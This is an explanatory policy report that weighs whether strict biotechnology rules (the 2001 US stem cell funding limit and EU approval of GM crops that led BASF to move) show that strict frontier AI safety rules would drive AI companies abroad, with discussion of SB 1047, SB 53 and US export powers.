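# Did strict biotechnology rules drive research abroad, and would AI rules do the same?

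## The two biotechnology cases and why they come up in debates about AI rules

A common objection to strict safety rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence is that the companies will move the work to a country with laxer rules. People on both sides of this argument look to biotechnology for evidence, and they cite two cases most often. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and some politicians and scientists warned that researchers would leave for countries such as Britain. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, citing European resistance to genetically modified crops. This report examines whether strict AI safety rules would drive work abroad and whether these two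 cases help answer that question.

The two cases involved different kinds of rules. The US government declined to fund certain research, which remained legal. The European Union required companies to get permission before putting a product in the fields or on the market.

### Human embryonic stem cells and the 2001 funding limit

A stem cell is a cell that has not yet specialised. It can copy itself and give rise to specialised cells. Adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, mainly replenish the tissue around them. Embryonic stem cells come from the inside of an embryo less than about a week old and can turn into virtually any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Scientists hoped to use them to replace the neurons that die in Parkinson's disease or the insulin-producing cells that people with diabetes lack. A "line" is a population of such cells, all descended from one original, that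 a laboratory keeps growing and can send in batches to colleagues anywhere.

Two American groups announced in November 1998 that they had isolated the human stem cells for the first time. The group at the University of Wisconsin used five-day-old embryos from fertility clinics, and nearly all later work followed its method. Fertility treatment usually produces more embryos than a couple needs, and clinics freeze the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013), a survey found nearly 400,000 frozen embryos in the United States, of which patients had set aside about 11,000 for research.

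The research is contested because taking the cells out destroys the embryo. In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* (2001), Bush reduced the dispute to whether a frozen embryo is a human life and whether embryos that clinics will destroy anyway should be used to save other lives. On the first question, one researcher had told him that the cluster of cells was only a "pre-embryo", because it could not develop on its own. An ethicist called that a callous rationalisation and told him that everyone alive had started the same way. On the second, many people thought that couples should be free to donate spare embryos to science, while others replied that the coming death of a living being does not justify experimenting on it. These moral objections to how scientists obtained the cells had little to do with danger to the public, which is the usual reason for AI safety rules.

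Levine observed in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) that the federal government pays for most basic biomedical research at American universities, chiefly through grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose research budget was then about $28 billion a year. Since 1996 Congress has attached a rider, known as the Dickey Amendment, to the yearly spending act that covers the NIH. It forbids spending that money on creating human embryos for research, or on research that destroys them or knowingly exposes them to more than a set level of risk. A private company, Geron, therefore paid for the 1998 breakthrough.

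The rider plainly covered extracting cells from an embryo, but it was less clear whether it covered research on cells that somebody else had already extracted with private money. In January 1999 the health department's general counsel concluded that the government could pay for this research, since the cells were not themselves embryos. The NIH turned that opinion into guidelines, which appeared in the Federal Register (2000) on 25 August. A cell line qualified if scientists had derived it without federal funds from a frozen embryo left over from fertility treatment. The people who had sought the treatment had to have given informed consent without being offered an inducement, and their doctor was not supposed to be the researcher deriving the cells. The government still could not fund the extraction itself. The guidelines set no cut-off date, so a line that a private laboratory derived years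 later could also have qualified.

No research was ever funded under the National Institutes of Health's 2000 guidelines for embryonic stem cell research. The panel that was to check the first applications was scheduled to meet on 25 April 2001, but the new Bush administration postponed the meeting while it reviewed the policy.

On 9 August Bush announced the result. He kept similar conditions on consent, payment and the source of the embryos, but limited federal money to research on lines that already existed that day, "where the life and death decision has already been made". Later lines were ineligible, whoever had paid for them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put the number of existing lines at more than 60, in about a dozen laboratories in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Sweden. The NIH's registry at first listed 78, but many proved unavailable or unfit for research,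 and scientists ended up with 21.

Whether Bush's 2001 decision tightened the rules depends on the comparison. The federal government had never before paid for research on human embryonic stem cells, so Bush could fairly present his decision as a first; the NIH announced the first spending in February 2002. But the decision was stricter than the August 2000 guidelines because it excluded all future stem cell lines from federal funding. People who cite 2001 as a case of strict rules are comparing the decision with those guidelines, under which no research had been funded.

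The limit did not apply to private, state or local money, as Furman, Murray and Stern pointed out in *Growing Stem Cells* (2010). Where state law allowed, an American company, or a university with a willing donor, could keep deriving new lines. By October 2006 five states had pledged funds, and California's voters had approved $3 billion. But a group that took federal grants for the approved lines and also wanted to study newer ones had to set up a second laboratory, so that no federal money supported the newer work. The Congressional Research Service described many of these laboratories as duplicates, built with funds that could have gone to research.

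President Barack Obama revoked the limit in March 2009, and the NIH had approved 503 lines by January 2026. That month the NIH (2026) paused its review of new lines while it considers whether other kinds of stem cell could replace embryonic ones. Scientists may still use federal money to work with the approved lines, but not to derive new ones. In April the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked the agency to lift the pause, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

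### GM crops and the European approval system

A GM (genetically modified) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating, usually to give it a useful trait such as resistance to an insect pest. Chemistry World reported in *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* that the EU allowed farmers to grow only two GM crops when BASF announced the move. These were Monsanto's American maize MON810 and BASF's own Amflora potato, which yields starch for industry.

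Nobody may grow or sell a GM crop in the EU without approval. A company first applies to the authorities of one member state. Its application must include a full environmental risk assessment, according to a Commission text in Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2003). The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* describes the later steps. The national authority sends its assessment to the Commission and the other member states. If any of them objects on grounds of risk, or if the assessment is unfavourable, the Commission asks the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser in this area, for an opinion. The Commission then proposes to grant or refuse the application, and representatives of the national governments vote on the proposal.

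The vote requires a qualified majority, which takes account of each country's population. If there is no such majority for or against, the Commission can take the proposal to an appeal committee, and if that committee also deadlocks, the Commission must decide itself. An approval lasts at most ten years, though the company can renew it, and requires that the crop be monitored and the product labeled.

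In principle, a company supplies evidence, scientists assess it and governments confirm the result, but the last step has worked badly. According to a Commission text carried by EUbusiness, votes on GM food, feed and cultivation "systematically" ended in no opinion. Governments deadlocked again over GM maize in July 2024 (European Commission, 2024). The EU approved no new GM crops from about 1998 to 2004, although no law had ordered a halt. A group of governments refused to support approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients.

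Approval could take so long that a product lost its commercial prospects. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission for farmers to grow its maize 1507, which resists certain moth larvae. In 2007 it took the Commission to court for failing to act. The Commission put a draft approval to the national representatives in February 2009, but they reached no opinion. According to EUbusiness, the application was still undecided in November 2013, despite favourable opinions from the food safety authority. A developer in Europe had to worry about both the science and whether a favourable scientific opinion would ever lead to a decision.

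Since 2015, member states have also been able to ban an EU-approved crop on their own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy. That power came too late to have influenced BASF.

This approval system governs the release and sale of crops. Laboratory research falls under separate rules on containment, so a company could engineer plants in Germany even if it had no prospect of selling them to German farmers, though it might not want to.

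### Frontier AI and affirmative safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A few companies build them, using very large amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law is aimed mainly at developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of such companies at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. With so few, the departure of even one would matter far more than the departure of one stem cell laboratory did.

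An affirmative safety rule requires a developer to show that a product is safe before going ahead. Without one, the state usually has to show that the product is dangerous before it can step in. Under such a rule, a frontier AI company might have to test whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, show that thieves could not easily steal the model, submit the evidence to a regulator, and wait for approval, which the regulator could refuse. Depending on the rule, the wait could come before the company released a model or before it trained one.

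SB 53 requires much of the same information, but developers don't have to wait for an official to approve a model. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within a day if the public is in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

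The EU requires developers to show that a GM crop is safe, and then puts its approval to a political vote. The 2001 limit on federal stem cell funding was closer to the loss of a subsidy, and no evidence could have made a line created on 10 August 2001 eligible for a grant. BASF's situation is therefore closer in form to what advocates of strict AI rules propose.

### What can move

"The research left" can describe quite different events.

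- A scientist takes a job abroad, as Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, did in 2001 when he left for Britain. Students, equipment and grants may or may not follow.
- A project moves when a team in another country takes it over. The people who started it can stay where they are and begin something else.
- A site moves when a company closes a laboratory or data centre in one country and opens a replacement in another.
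- A headquarters can move with hardly any researchers, or with most of them.
- New investment goes elsewhere. Everything that exists stays put, but the next laboratory opens in another country. This is hard to measure, because companies seldom announce the buildings they decided against.
- A product launch moves when a company sells first, or only, in other markets. The research behind the product may not change at all.

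In this report, relocation means moving research staff, projects or sites to another jurisdiction. A company that changes only its registered address has not relocated. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to do something in order to come under weaker rules. The two often occur together, but a scientist who moves for a better salary has relocated without arbitrage, and a company that keeps its laboratories at home but launches its product abroad to come under weaker rules has engaged in arbitrage without relocating. Showing that a move was arbitrage therefore requires evidence of the motive as well as evidence that the move took place.

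Strict rules may also stop research instead of moving it abroad. A cancelled project and a relocated one look the same in the statistics of the country that lost them. But a safety rule may have served its purpose if dangerous work stops, and may have made matters worse if the work continues abroad under weaker supervision. BASF announced some cancellation and some relocation when it said it would stop developing GM crops for the European market and concentrate the rest of its plant biotechnology in North and South America.

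Some people conclude from this history that strict rules drive research abroad, and that the country with the rules then loses both the research and its influence over how safely others do it. Others argue that most research stays near its funding, collaborators and customers, and that frontier AI would be harder to move abroad than biotechnology was because it depends on scarce chips and enormous data centres.

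## The view that strict rules drive research away

According to this view, even a rule that falls short of a ban can drive research away by making some kind of work more expensive or less certain in one country than in another. The most sought-after researchers leave first because they have the most offers from abroad, and students, colleagues and funders follow them. After a few years the new country has the laboratories and the trained people, and the old one can't win them back just by repealing the rule. If this is right, a few departures could do great damage if the people leaving are the ones others follow.

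Stem cell scientists described each of these steps in the years around 2001. Some were put off because they would need a second, privately funded laboratory to study newer cell lines. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how embryonic stem cells turn into brain cells, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field". He was cutting back but not leaving. Rex Chisholm, who directed Northwestern University's Center for Genetic Medicine, explained why others might leave in The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002). He said that scientists who are driven to understand a disease, but are not allowed to do the work they care about, "start looking for other places to work".

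Britain was ready to recruit top foreign scientists. Its Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical research, had a scheme that gave them up to £1 million without asking for a detailed research proposal. A leading article in Times Higher Education predicted that "research dollars will follow the scientists" who led the best programmes, wherever they settled. Chisholm also worried about students, many of whom had come from China for opportunities they lacked at home. He thought they would stop coming if American laboratories could not do certain kinds of research.

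BioEdge's *US stem cell scientists bemoan lost opportunities* described American researchers as sidelined while laboratories in countries such as the Czech Republic, South Korea and Sweden created most of the new stem cell lines.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Almost everyone cited the example of Roger Pedersen, a developmental biologist who had spent three decades at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Vaughan (2012), a communications officer at Stanford's stem cell institute, recorded Pedersen's account of why he left UCSF.

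In the autumn of 2000 Pedersen took a short sabbatical at Cambridge, where he watched the British Parliament debate embryonic stem cell research and decide to allow it for treating serious diseases. He offered his help to one of the debaters, Sir Keith Peters, who headed Cambridge's clinical school. Peters replied, "You could come here." Pedersen thought he was joking. Pedersen had applied to the NIH for a grant under its August 2000 guidelines and was looking forward to a good result.

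Shortly after he got home in early 2001, NIH headquarters phoned to say that it was ending his application. His laboratory still had enough money from a University of California grant that matched a contribution by Geron, the company behind the 1998 breakthrough. But all of his stem cell funding now depended on this one arrangement, and his father's sawmill had closed when its main customer went out of business. He feared that Geron would lose interest, because it most wanted stem cells from cloned human embryos, which his laboratory could not produce.

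Then, in April 2001, he had to suspend his privately funded work on campus deriving new cell lines. No law forbade the work, but the federal government helped pay the general costs of running UCSF's buildings, and NIH policy left it unclear whether embryo research funded by others therefore had to take place elsewhere.

Pedersen got back in touch with Peters. On 16 July Pedersen announced that he would move to Cambridge, saying he wanted to continue his research "with public support" (Times Higher Education, *US fears brain drain to UK*, 2001). He arrived in September to a professorship and about £1 million from the MRC.

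A year later, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede" of scientists across the Atlantic. Pedersen was still putting his team together and had yet to publish a paper from Britain. But he had become the centre of a new Cambridge consortium of some 25 research groups with £30 million in funding between them, and another 25 groups had affiliated. He told Vaughan that he had found "a supersaturated solution of talent and ideas" and had been the seed that made it crystallise. His arrival did set off a cluster, as the argument predicts, but one made up largely of people who were already there. By 2005 he was head of the £16.5 million Cambridge Stem Cell Institute, and he told Maurizi in *Il signore delle staminali* (2005) that leaving was the best career decision of his life.

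Pedersen's case fits the first half of the argument well. He left partly because American policy was uncertain and partly because he had an attractive offer. His case is weaker evidence about the 2001 funding limit, because he decided to leave before Bush announced it on 9 August. The introduction to Maurizi's interview gets this order wrong. The older ban on federal funding for embryo research did influence him, as did the new administration's refusal to carry out the 2000 guidelines.

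It is also doubtful that he was escaping strict regulation. British law allowed him to do more, including research on embryos created for the purpose. But as he explained to Maurizi, every project on human embryos in Britain needed a licence from a national authority, which could inspect the laboratory, and offenders risked jail. The country he left required no federal licence for private embryo research. Britain's advantages were public money and a law that Parliament had already settled.

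Campaigners in California cited Pedersen's departure when they asked for state money to replace the missing federal grants. Vaughan called the threat of losing more researchers a driving force behind Proposition 71, the 2004 ballot measure that set up the state's $3 billion programme. In 2012 Pedersen came back for a one-year sabbatical at Stanford, while keeping his post at Cambridge, and said he was happy about the "very good health" of the state's stem cell research. This counts somewhat against the claim that lost research is hard to regain, although few places could spend $3 billion in response to a departure.

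### Warnings of a "reverse brain drain"

In 2001, people began to predict that scientists would leave the United States for Europe, reversing the usual "brain drain." Brickley's *Scientists Seek Passports to Freer Environments* quoted Harry Griffin, assistant director of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. "I'm sure we are going to see a reverse brain drain," he said. Haile Debas, the dean of UCSF's medical school, shared the concern.

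Others were more guarded. Lawrence Goldstein of the University of California, San Diego, told Times Higher Education that an exodus could happen if years went by without federal money while promising results came in from Britain. Tony Mazzaschi of the Association of American Medical Colleges expected that some academics might leave their universities for drug companies, which would have kept them in the country. The MRC said one other stem cell researcher had already come to Oxford from Harvard and several more had made enquiries.

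After Bush's speech, the warnings became more definite. Jonathan Moreno of the University of Virginia said in *Scientists Worry About Bush Stem Cell Policy* that "it's already happening", since some American companies had made arrangements with British partners. Geron, for example, was doing much of its stem cell work in Scotland. Pedersen compared the policy to President Kennedy promising to reach the moon using only existing rockets. He said "the work will be carried out elsewhere" unless the government revisited the policy within a couple of years.

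These people knew the field, but several of them had a stake in the outcome. Griffin's institute stood to gain if American scientists came to Britain, and the American deans and professors wanted federal grants. Most of the 2001 warnings also came before the decision of 9 August, while the choice still seemed to be between federal funding and none. The decision fell between the two. Speaking eight months later, Chisholm sympathised with Pedersen but did not foresee a mass exodus. These predictions do not show how many scientists eventually left.

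### The reaction to BASF's departure

The day after BASF's announcement in January 2012, Manfred Nuessel, president of the German association of farming cooperatives, called it "disastrous for Europe as a location for agricultural industries", according to CHEManager's *German Farm Group Regrets BASF's GMO Move To U.S* (2012). He asked for a political and social climate in which biotechnology companies would not be "forced to transfer their activities abroad".

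In July 2004, BASF's chief executive, Jürgen Hambrecht, warned that the company might move its GM crop research to the United States unless Europe became more receptive to new technologies, according to a Financial Times article reproduced in GMWatch's *BASF's GM division may quit Europe* (2004). BASF carried out the threat, though only after seven and a half years, so people who believe that companies mean such threats can cite it as an example.

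Nuessel put much of the blame on protesters, who had repeatedly destroyed fields of GM crops in Germany. A faster approval system would not have stopped them. If he was right, the company's decision was partly a response to public hostility, which can exist with or without strict rules. The Green group in the European Parliament welcomed the announcement as "very good news" in *BASF out of Europe* (Greens/EFA, 2012).

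### How often AI writers use these cases

Few writers on AI rules mention either case by name, and those who discuss biotechnology tend to make a different point. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) wrote *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They cited bans on GM crops as a warning against making AI developers prove safety in advance. They argued that the bans had raised food prices and caused deaths in Africa, but did not mention research moving abroad. They also accepted that such a rule makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. Advocates of strict rules for frontier AI say the same of AI, so much of their disagreement with Castro and McLaughlin is about how dangerous the technology is.

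*Freeze! You Are Under a Ban*, a student thesis by the pseudonymous FatStarfish (2023), used the 2001 stem cell limit to comment on the regulation of innovation in general. It compared patents on human embryonic stem cells with patents on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was developing at a similar pace, and found that the limit significantly reduced American stem cell patents. The fall could mean that work moved abroad or that scientists like Gage did less of it.

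Scientists who opposed the stem cell restrictions did not necessarily oppose strict oversight. The stem cell biologist Irving Weissman attacked research restrictions he considered irrational, but in *The Ghost of Lysenko* he praised the American rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Governments nearly banned the technique. Instead they required researchers to submit their plans to national and local committees for approval, "and research prospered". These rules are among the closest biotechnology examples to an affirmative safety rule, and they are evidence against the view that strict rules drive research away.

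### The forecast for California's SB 1047

In AI policy, people have most famously applied the argument to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to give assurances that a model posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. That requirement makes it closer to an affirmative safety rule than the later SB 53 is.

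Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a short slide deck dated 12 August, predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publicised the forecast in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

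Encina argued that companies could not be sure which costs counted towards the $100 million, such as salaries, data or earlier training runs, and that the bill's separate computing threshold would cover more start-ups as computing power grew. Both points came from a question-and-answer page by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Encina's most substantial point was that researchers had found attacks that bypassed the safety protections of many leading models, so a developer might be unable to affirm honestly that its model posed no unreasonable risk. If no developer could give that assurance, the rule would work like a ban and give companies good reason to leave.

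Encina gave little support for its prediction. It did not estimate how many companies would leave or model how a company decides. Its figures showed how much California could lose, but not how likely that loss was. They included 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list and $27.4 billion of start-up investment in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023. The 111,259 jobs it cited belonged to a statistical category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally. Encina reported from one source that 59% of American AI job postings were in the Bay Area, and from another that 15% were in the whole of California, without explaining the difference. It also described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32% increase. The correct figure is about 132%, and the Chamber repeated the mistake.

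Encina's forecast, even taken at face value, was that companies would prefer other American states to foreign countries, because those states already had clusters of AI firms and would be cheaper to reach. The same reasoning suggests that a federal rule would be much harder to avoid, because it would apply in every state.

### National rivalry and the case for international rules

Much of the political argument about AI is that regulation would cost the United States its lead even if no researchers moved abroad, because Chinese laboratories would keep working while American ones waited. Abiri (2025), who criticises this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traced how governments and companies present safety rules as a gift to foreign rivals. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking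 off". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri replied that leads in AI are too brief to justify sacrificing safety, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If so, the last step of the biotechnology argument is also doubtful, because a country that fell behind might catch up just as fast.

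People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have a version of this argument, in which the danger is that the work continues under worse supervision. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) predicted that if one or more Western countries halted the development of more powerful models, the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, possibly by working remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad, and other governments would take the opportunity to attract AI investment. If so, the pause would mainly stop the more cautious researchers.

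This prospect is more worrying than anything in Pedersen's story, since he moved into a system of licences and inspections. It also depends on other countries having both enough computing power to rent and companies willing to hire.

Belrose concluded that governments should not impose a pause. She thought a worldwide one was unlikely and that enforcing it would risk permanent tyranny. Others start from the same concern and conclude that the rules must be international. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that regulation has to cross borders because private developers can operate in several jurisdictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised a debate among people who regard AI as dangerous, reported some agreement that a successful pause would need participating governments to stop exporting advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

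*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further with a draft treaty that would restrict research that makes AI more capable even without additional computing power, and ban research into more efficient AI chips. For enforcement at home, however, it assumes that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", a point the brain-drain argument tends to leave out. It suggests that governments could therefore begin by regulating what researchers may publish and who may fund them.

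## The view that research mostly stays, and that frontier AI could not leave

People who doubt that strict rules drive research away point out that most American stem cell scientists stayed after 2001 because they found other funding or other topics. They also argue that a frontier AI developer leaving the United States would need to take things with it that the government can keep in the country. Either claim could be true without the other, because the first is about what scientists wanted to do and the second is about what a government would let companies do.

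### The missing exodus

Nearly three years after Bush's decision, the Boston Globe's *US stem cell research lagging* (2004) gave a gloomy account of how much of the work was happening abroad, but none of the researchers it contacted had seen signs of the brain drain critics had predicted. The newspaper partly credited private donors. Harvard was trying to raise $100 million for stem cell research, and UCSF had begun a similar effort with $5 million from Andy Grove of Intel.

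The field could grow abroad without researchers leaving the United States. Petr Dvorak, a Czech biologist, ran one of the new foreign laboratories in Brno, and he had not moved there from another country. With support from the Czech government, his team had derived three stem cell lines and was working on four more. American researchers were not leaving, although the United States was losing its lead in making new lines, which is a real harm.

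Later research largely agrees with the scientists the newspaper asked. A survey summarised in BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* found more job offers but no confirmed migration. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect on American publications in the field.

Scientists could stay partly because the gap in federal money was small enough for others to fill. In *Who's funding stem cell research*, James Fossett of the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research centre, estimated that only about $40 million of the roughly $640 million the NIH spent each year on all stem cell research went to human embryonic cells. Vakili and colleagues report that American states provided $250 million for that work in 2007. By 2010 the states were paying for most of it, according to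 the Georgia Institute of Technology's *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010). Levine, who studied the state programmes, had no doubt that they "drew a lot of scientists into the field", but he was less sure how many were committed to it and how many had relabelled their work to qualify for the money.

This explanation also limits what the stem cell case can show about AI. Many stem cell scientists stayed in their own country because other funders provided the money their government refused to. An AI company facing an affirmative safety rule would lack that remedy, because outside funding can't replace a regulator's approval of a model.

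### Departures with other causes

By February 2005 Catherine Verfaillie, who directed the University of Minnesota's Stem Cell Institute and was one of the country's best-known stem cell researchers, had announced that she would leave to set up a similar centre at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium. She said her reasons were personal, not political, according to American Medical News' *Stem cell researcher heads to Europe* (2005), although her departure looked like a repeat of Pedersen's. She had come from Belgium in 1987 for a six-month research programme and stayed. Leuven was her old university, and she had family in Belgium.

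Verfaillie's research makes her explanation easier to believe. She was famous for work on adult stem cells from bone marrow, which the 2001 limit did not affect. Bush's supporters cited her results as proof that embryonic cells were unnecessary, a conclusion she rejected. But she told the Minnesota Daily that Belgium had a more open policy and gave such research more public money, so policy may have made going home more attractive. She also planned to split the next two years between the two universities, so Minnesota did not lose her immediately. A simple count of prominent stem cell scientists who left America would still include her alongside Pedersen.

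Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two geneticists at the National Cancer Institute, are a harder case. They considered Stanford but moved to Singapore to do stem cell research. Lawsuits over conflicts of interest and weak oversight had stopped California from issuing the bonds for its stem cell programme, and the couple wrote that they would have come to Stanford "if the Proposition 71 money were in hand", according to California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab*. They attributed their choice to the delay in state funding, though the federal limit may have contributed by making that funding so important.

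Once California could pay for stem cell research, it recruited heavily. California Healthline's *Embryonic Stem Cell Funding Draws Scientists to State* described universities attracting scientists from states and countries with tighter restrictions. The state's funding agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), counted more than 100 faculty-level recruits after 2006. But BioEdge's *Reality check for California stem cell initiative* quoted Brock Reeve of the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, a rival in Massachusetts, as saying, "I do not see a migration." Some well-known researchers who had supposedly moved to California had only opened satellite laboratories there.

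Neither side was neutral, since the agency had to justify its spending and Reeve's institute competed for the same people. Even so, a hundred hires in a growing field don't mean that other places lost a hundred scientists. Researchers who did move in response to policy could often stay in the country. In *States, Private Funders to Lead on Stem Cells*, Fossett counted five states that banned embryonic stem cell research and as many as ten that supported stem cell research in some form. He thought the supportive states had been at least partly successful in attracting researchers.

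### Work that stopped instead of moving

Some people accept that the 2001 limit did harm but think it stopped research more often than it sent it abroad. Fred Gage, who had cut back his embryonic stem cell research in San Diego, told The Scientist that working under the restrictions was "time consuming" and took resources from his other projects. The Boston Globe reported that other leading scientists never entered the field because they thought it too risky. Ole Isacson, a Parkinson's disease researcher at Harvard Medical School, compared his position with Dvorak's and said that for Americans it was "like trying to swim on dry land". None of these people emigrated, so a count of departures would miss this harm.

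It might also miss departures that came later. The scientists who saw no brain drain in 2004 included people with established laboratories, which are hard to leave. John Gearhart of Johns Hopkins University, one of the founders of the field, said many younger scientists in his laboratory were interested in further training abroad. Some of his colleagues worried that scientists who went abroad to train would stay there.

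An AI company would be making the equivalent of Gage's choice if it responded to a strict rule on training larger models by moving its staff to smaller models or to products. That would be cheaper than opening a laboratory in another country.

### How the United States could block a departure

No American law prevented Pedersen from going to Cambridge, but a frontier AI company might face exit controls, which are legal powers to stop goods, money or know-how from leaving a country.

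The main American exit controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. They require a licence to send certain goods to certain destinations, and they also cover intangible technology, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained. An engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as exporting it to the colleague's home country. The bureau normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but it can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China and, in June 2026, to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The government lifted the restriction on the models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude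 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The most detailed argument that these powers would keep AI developers in the country is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It considers a company so unhappy with American politics or federal regulation that it wants to escape the government's reach entirely. To do so, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

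The chips are the easiest thing for the government to keep from leaving the country. Export rules already cover them, and the president can change those rules without asking Congress. Carrying a chip across the border counts as an export even if the company still owns it. The government has used the same rules to cut off supplies to the Chinese company Huawei.

A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have read that condition broadly, and Redwood Research expected it to cover the risk of frontier AI leaving American control. Even a company that left its chips behind would almost certainly need to deal with foreigners to move, and the president could block those dealings. Redwood thinks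 a court ruling against President Trump's tariffs does not weaken this power, because tariffs are taxes rather than prohibitions. People who break either law can go to prison.

The company could not avoid these laws by leaving quietly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and move millions of chips out of data centres that are easy to watch. Smugglers, by comparison, move chips in batches of a few thousand. Banks, cloud providers and shipping firms would break the law by helping.

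The remaining option is to abandon everything in America and start again. Redwood Research thought a company that did this would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead, since much of its computing power is probably in the United States. Replacing the chips would be hard because their manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. The company would also lose its American investors and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Its researchers would remember a lot, but probably not enough to compete with its American rivals.

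This shows that a president could block a departure, but whether one would depends on politics. Redwood Research compared the likely shock of a departure to that of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the government has bought a tenth of Intel. Redwood expected the US government to object even to a move to an allied country, and noted that it had threatened sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

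Redwood concluded that the big American developers will stay for the foreseeable future, even if they would strongly prefer to leave. In its view, they therefore can't use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation, as they have tried to do before. If that is right, Congress could largely ignore a company's threat to leave over a federal safety law.

The argument applies much less to a state legislature. A company that disliked a Californian law could move its staff, chips and models to Texas without exporting anything, which is roughly what Encina forecast in 2024. The argument also doesn't apply to most other governments, because few have comparable power over the world's chips and banks.

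### Objections to the Redwood argument

A company might be able to leave the United States without moving any chips. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, so one could move its offices and researchers to Europe and keep training its models in American data centres. Redwood Research replied that the American government could still enforce its restrictions on such a company through the cloud provider. That is a good answer if the government is willing to regulate cloud customers. A safety rule that applied only to developers based in the United States would not cover the company until the rule was changed.

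Model weights are also much easier to move than chips. They are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration put weights on the export control list, but they stayed there only briefly, as Lawfare noted. The Commerce Department claimed authority over the models anyway in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, partly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that the existing rules cover the models themselves.

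Redwood's argument relies on the emergency powers act to block the transfer of weights, so it does not depend on how that dispute ends. Redwood also expected the authorities to notice if a highly capable model appeared abroad without a long training run behind it. A company that moved its weights abroad would still need chips to train its next model, or competitors would overtake it.

It is less certain that a president would use these powers. The Trump administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which critics of Redwood Research's argument cite as evidence that commercial interests can prevail over security concerns. Redwood considered chip sales different from a company leaving, because the sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and the government can stop them later if AI becomes more strategically important. Bringing back a company that had left would be much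 harder.

Those are sensible reasons to expect a president to act, but that expectation is still a prediction about politicians. The people who write a safety law may not be the people who can stop a company from leaving. If Congress passed a strict law that the president disliked, the president might prefer to use a company's threat to leave as an argument for repeal, so legislators can't be certain that the executive would help them.

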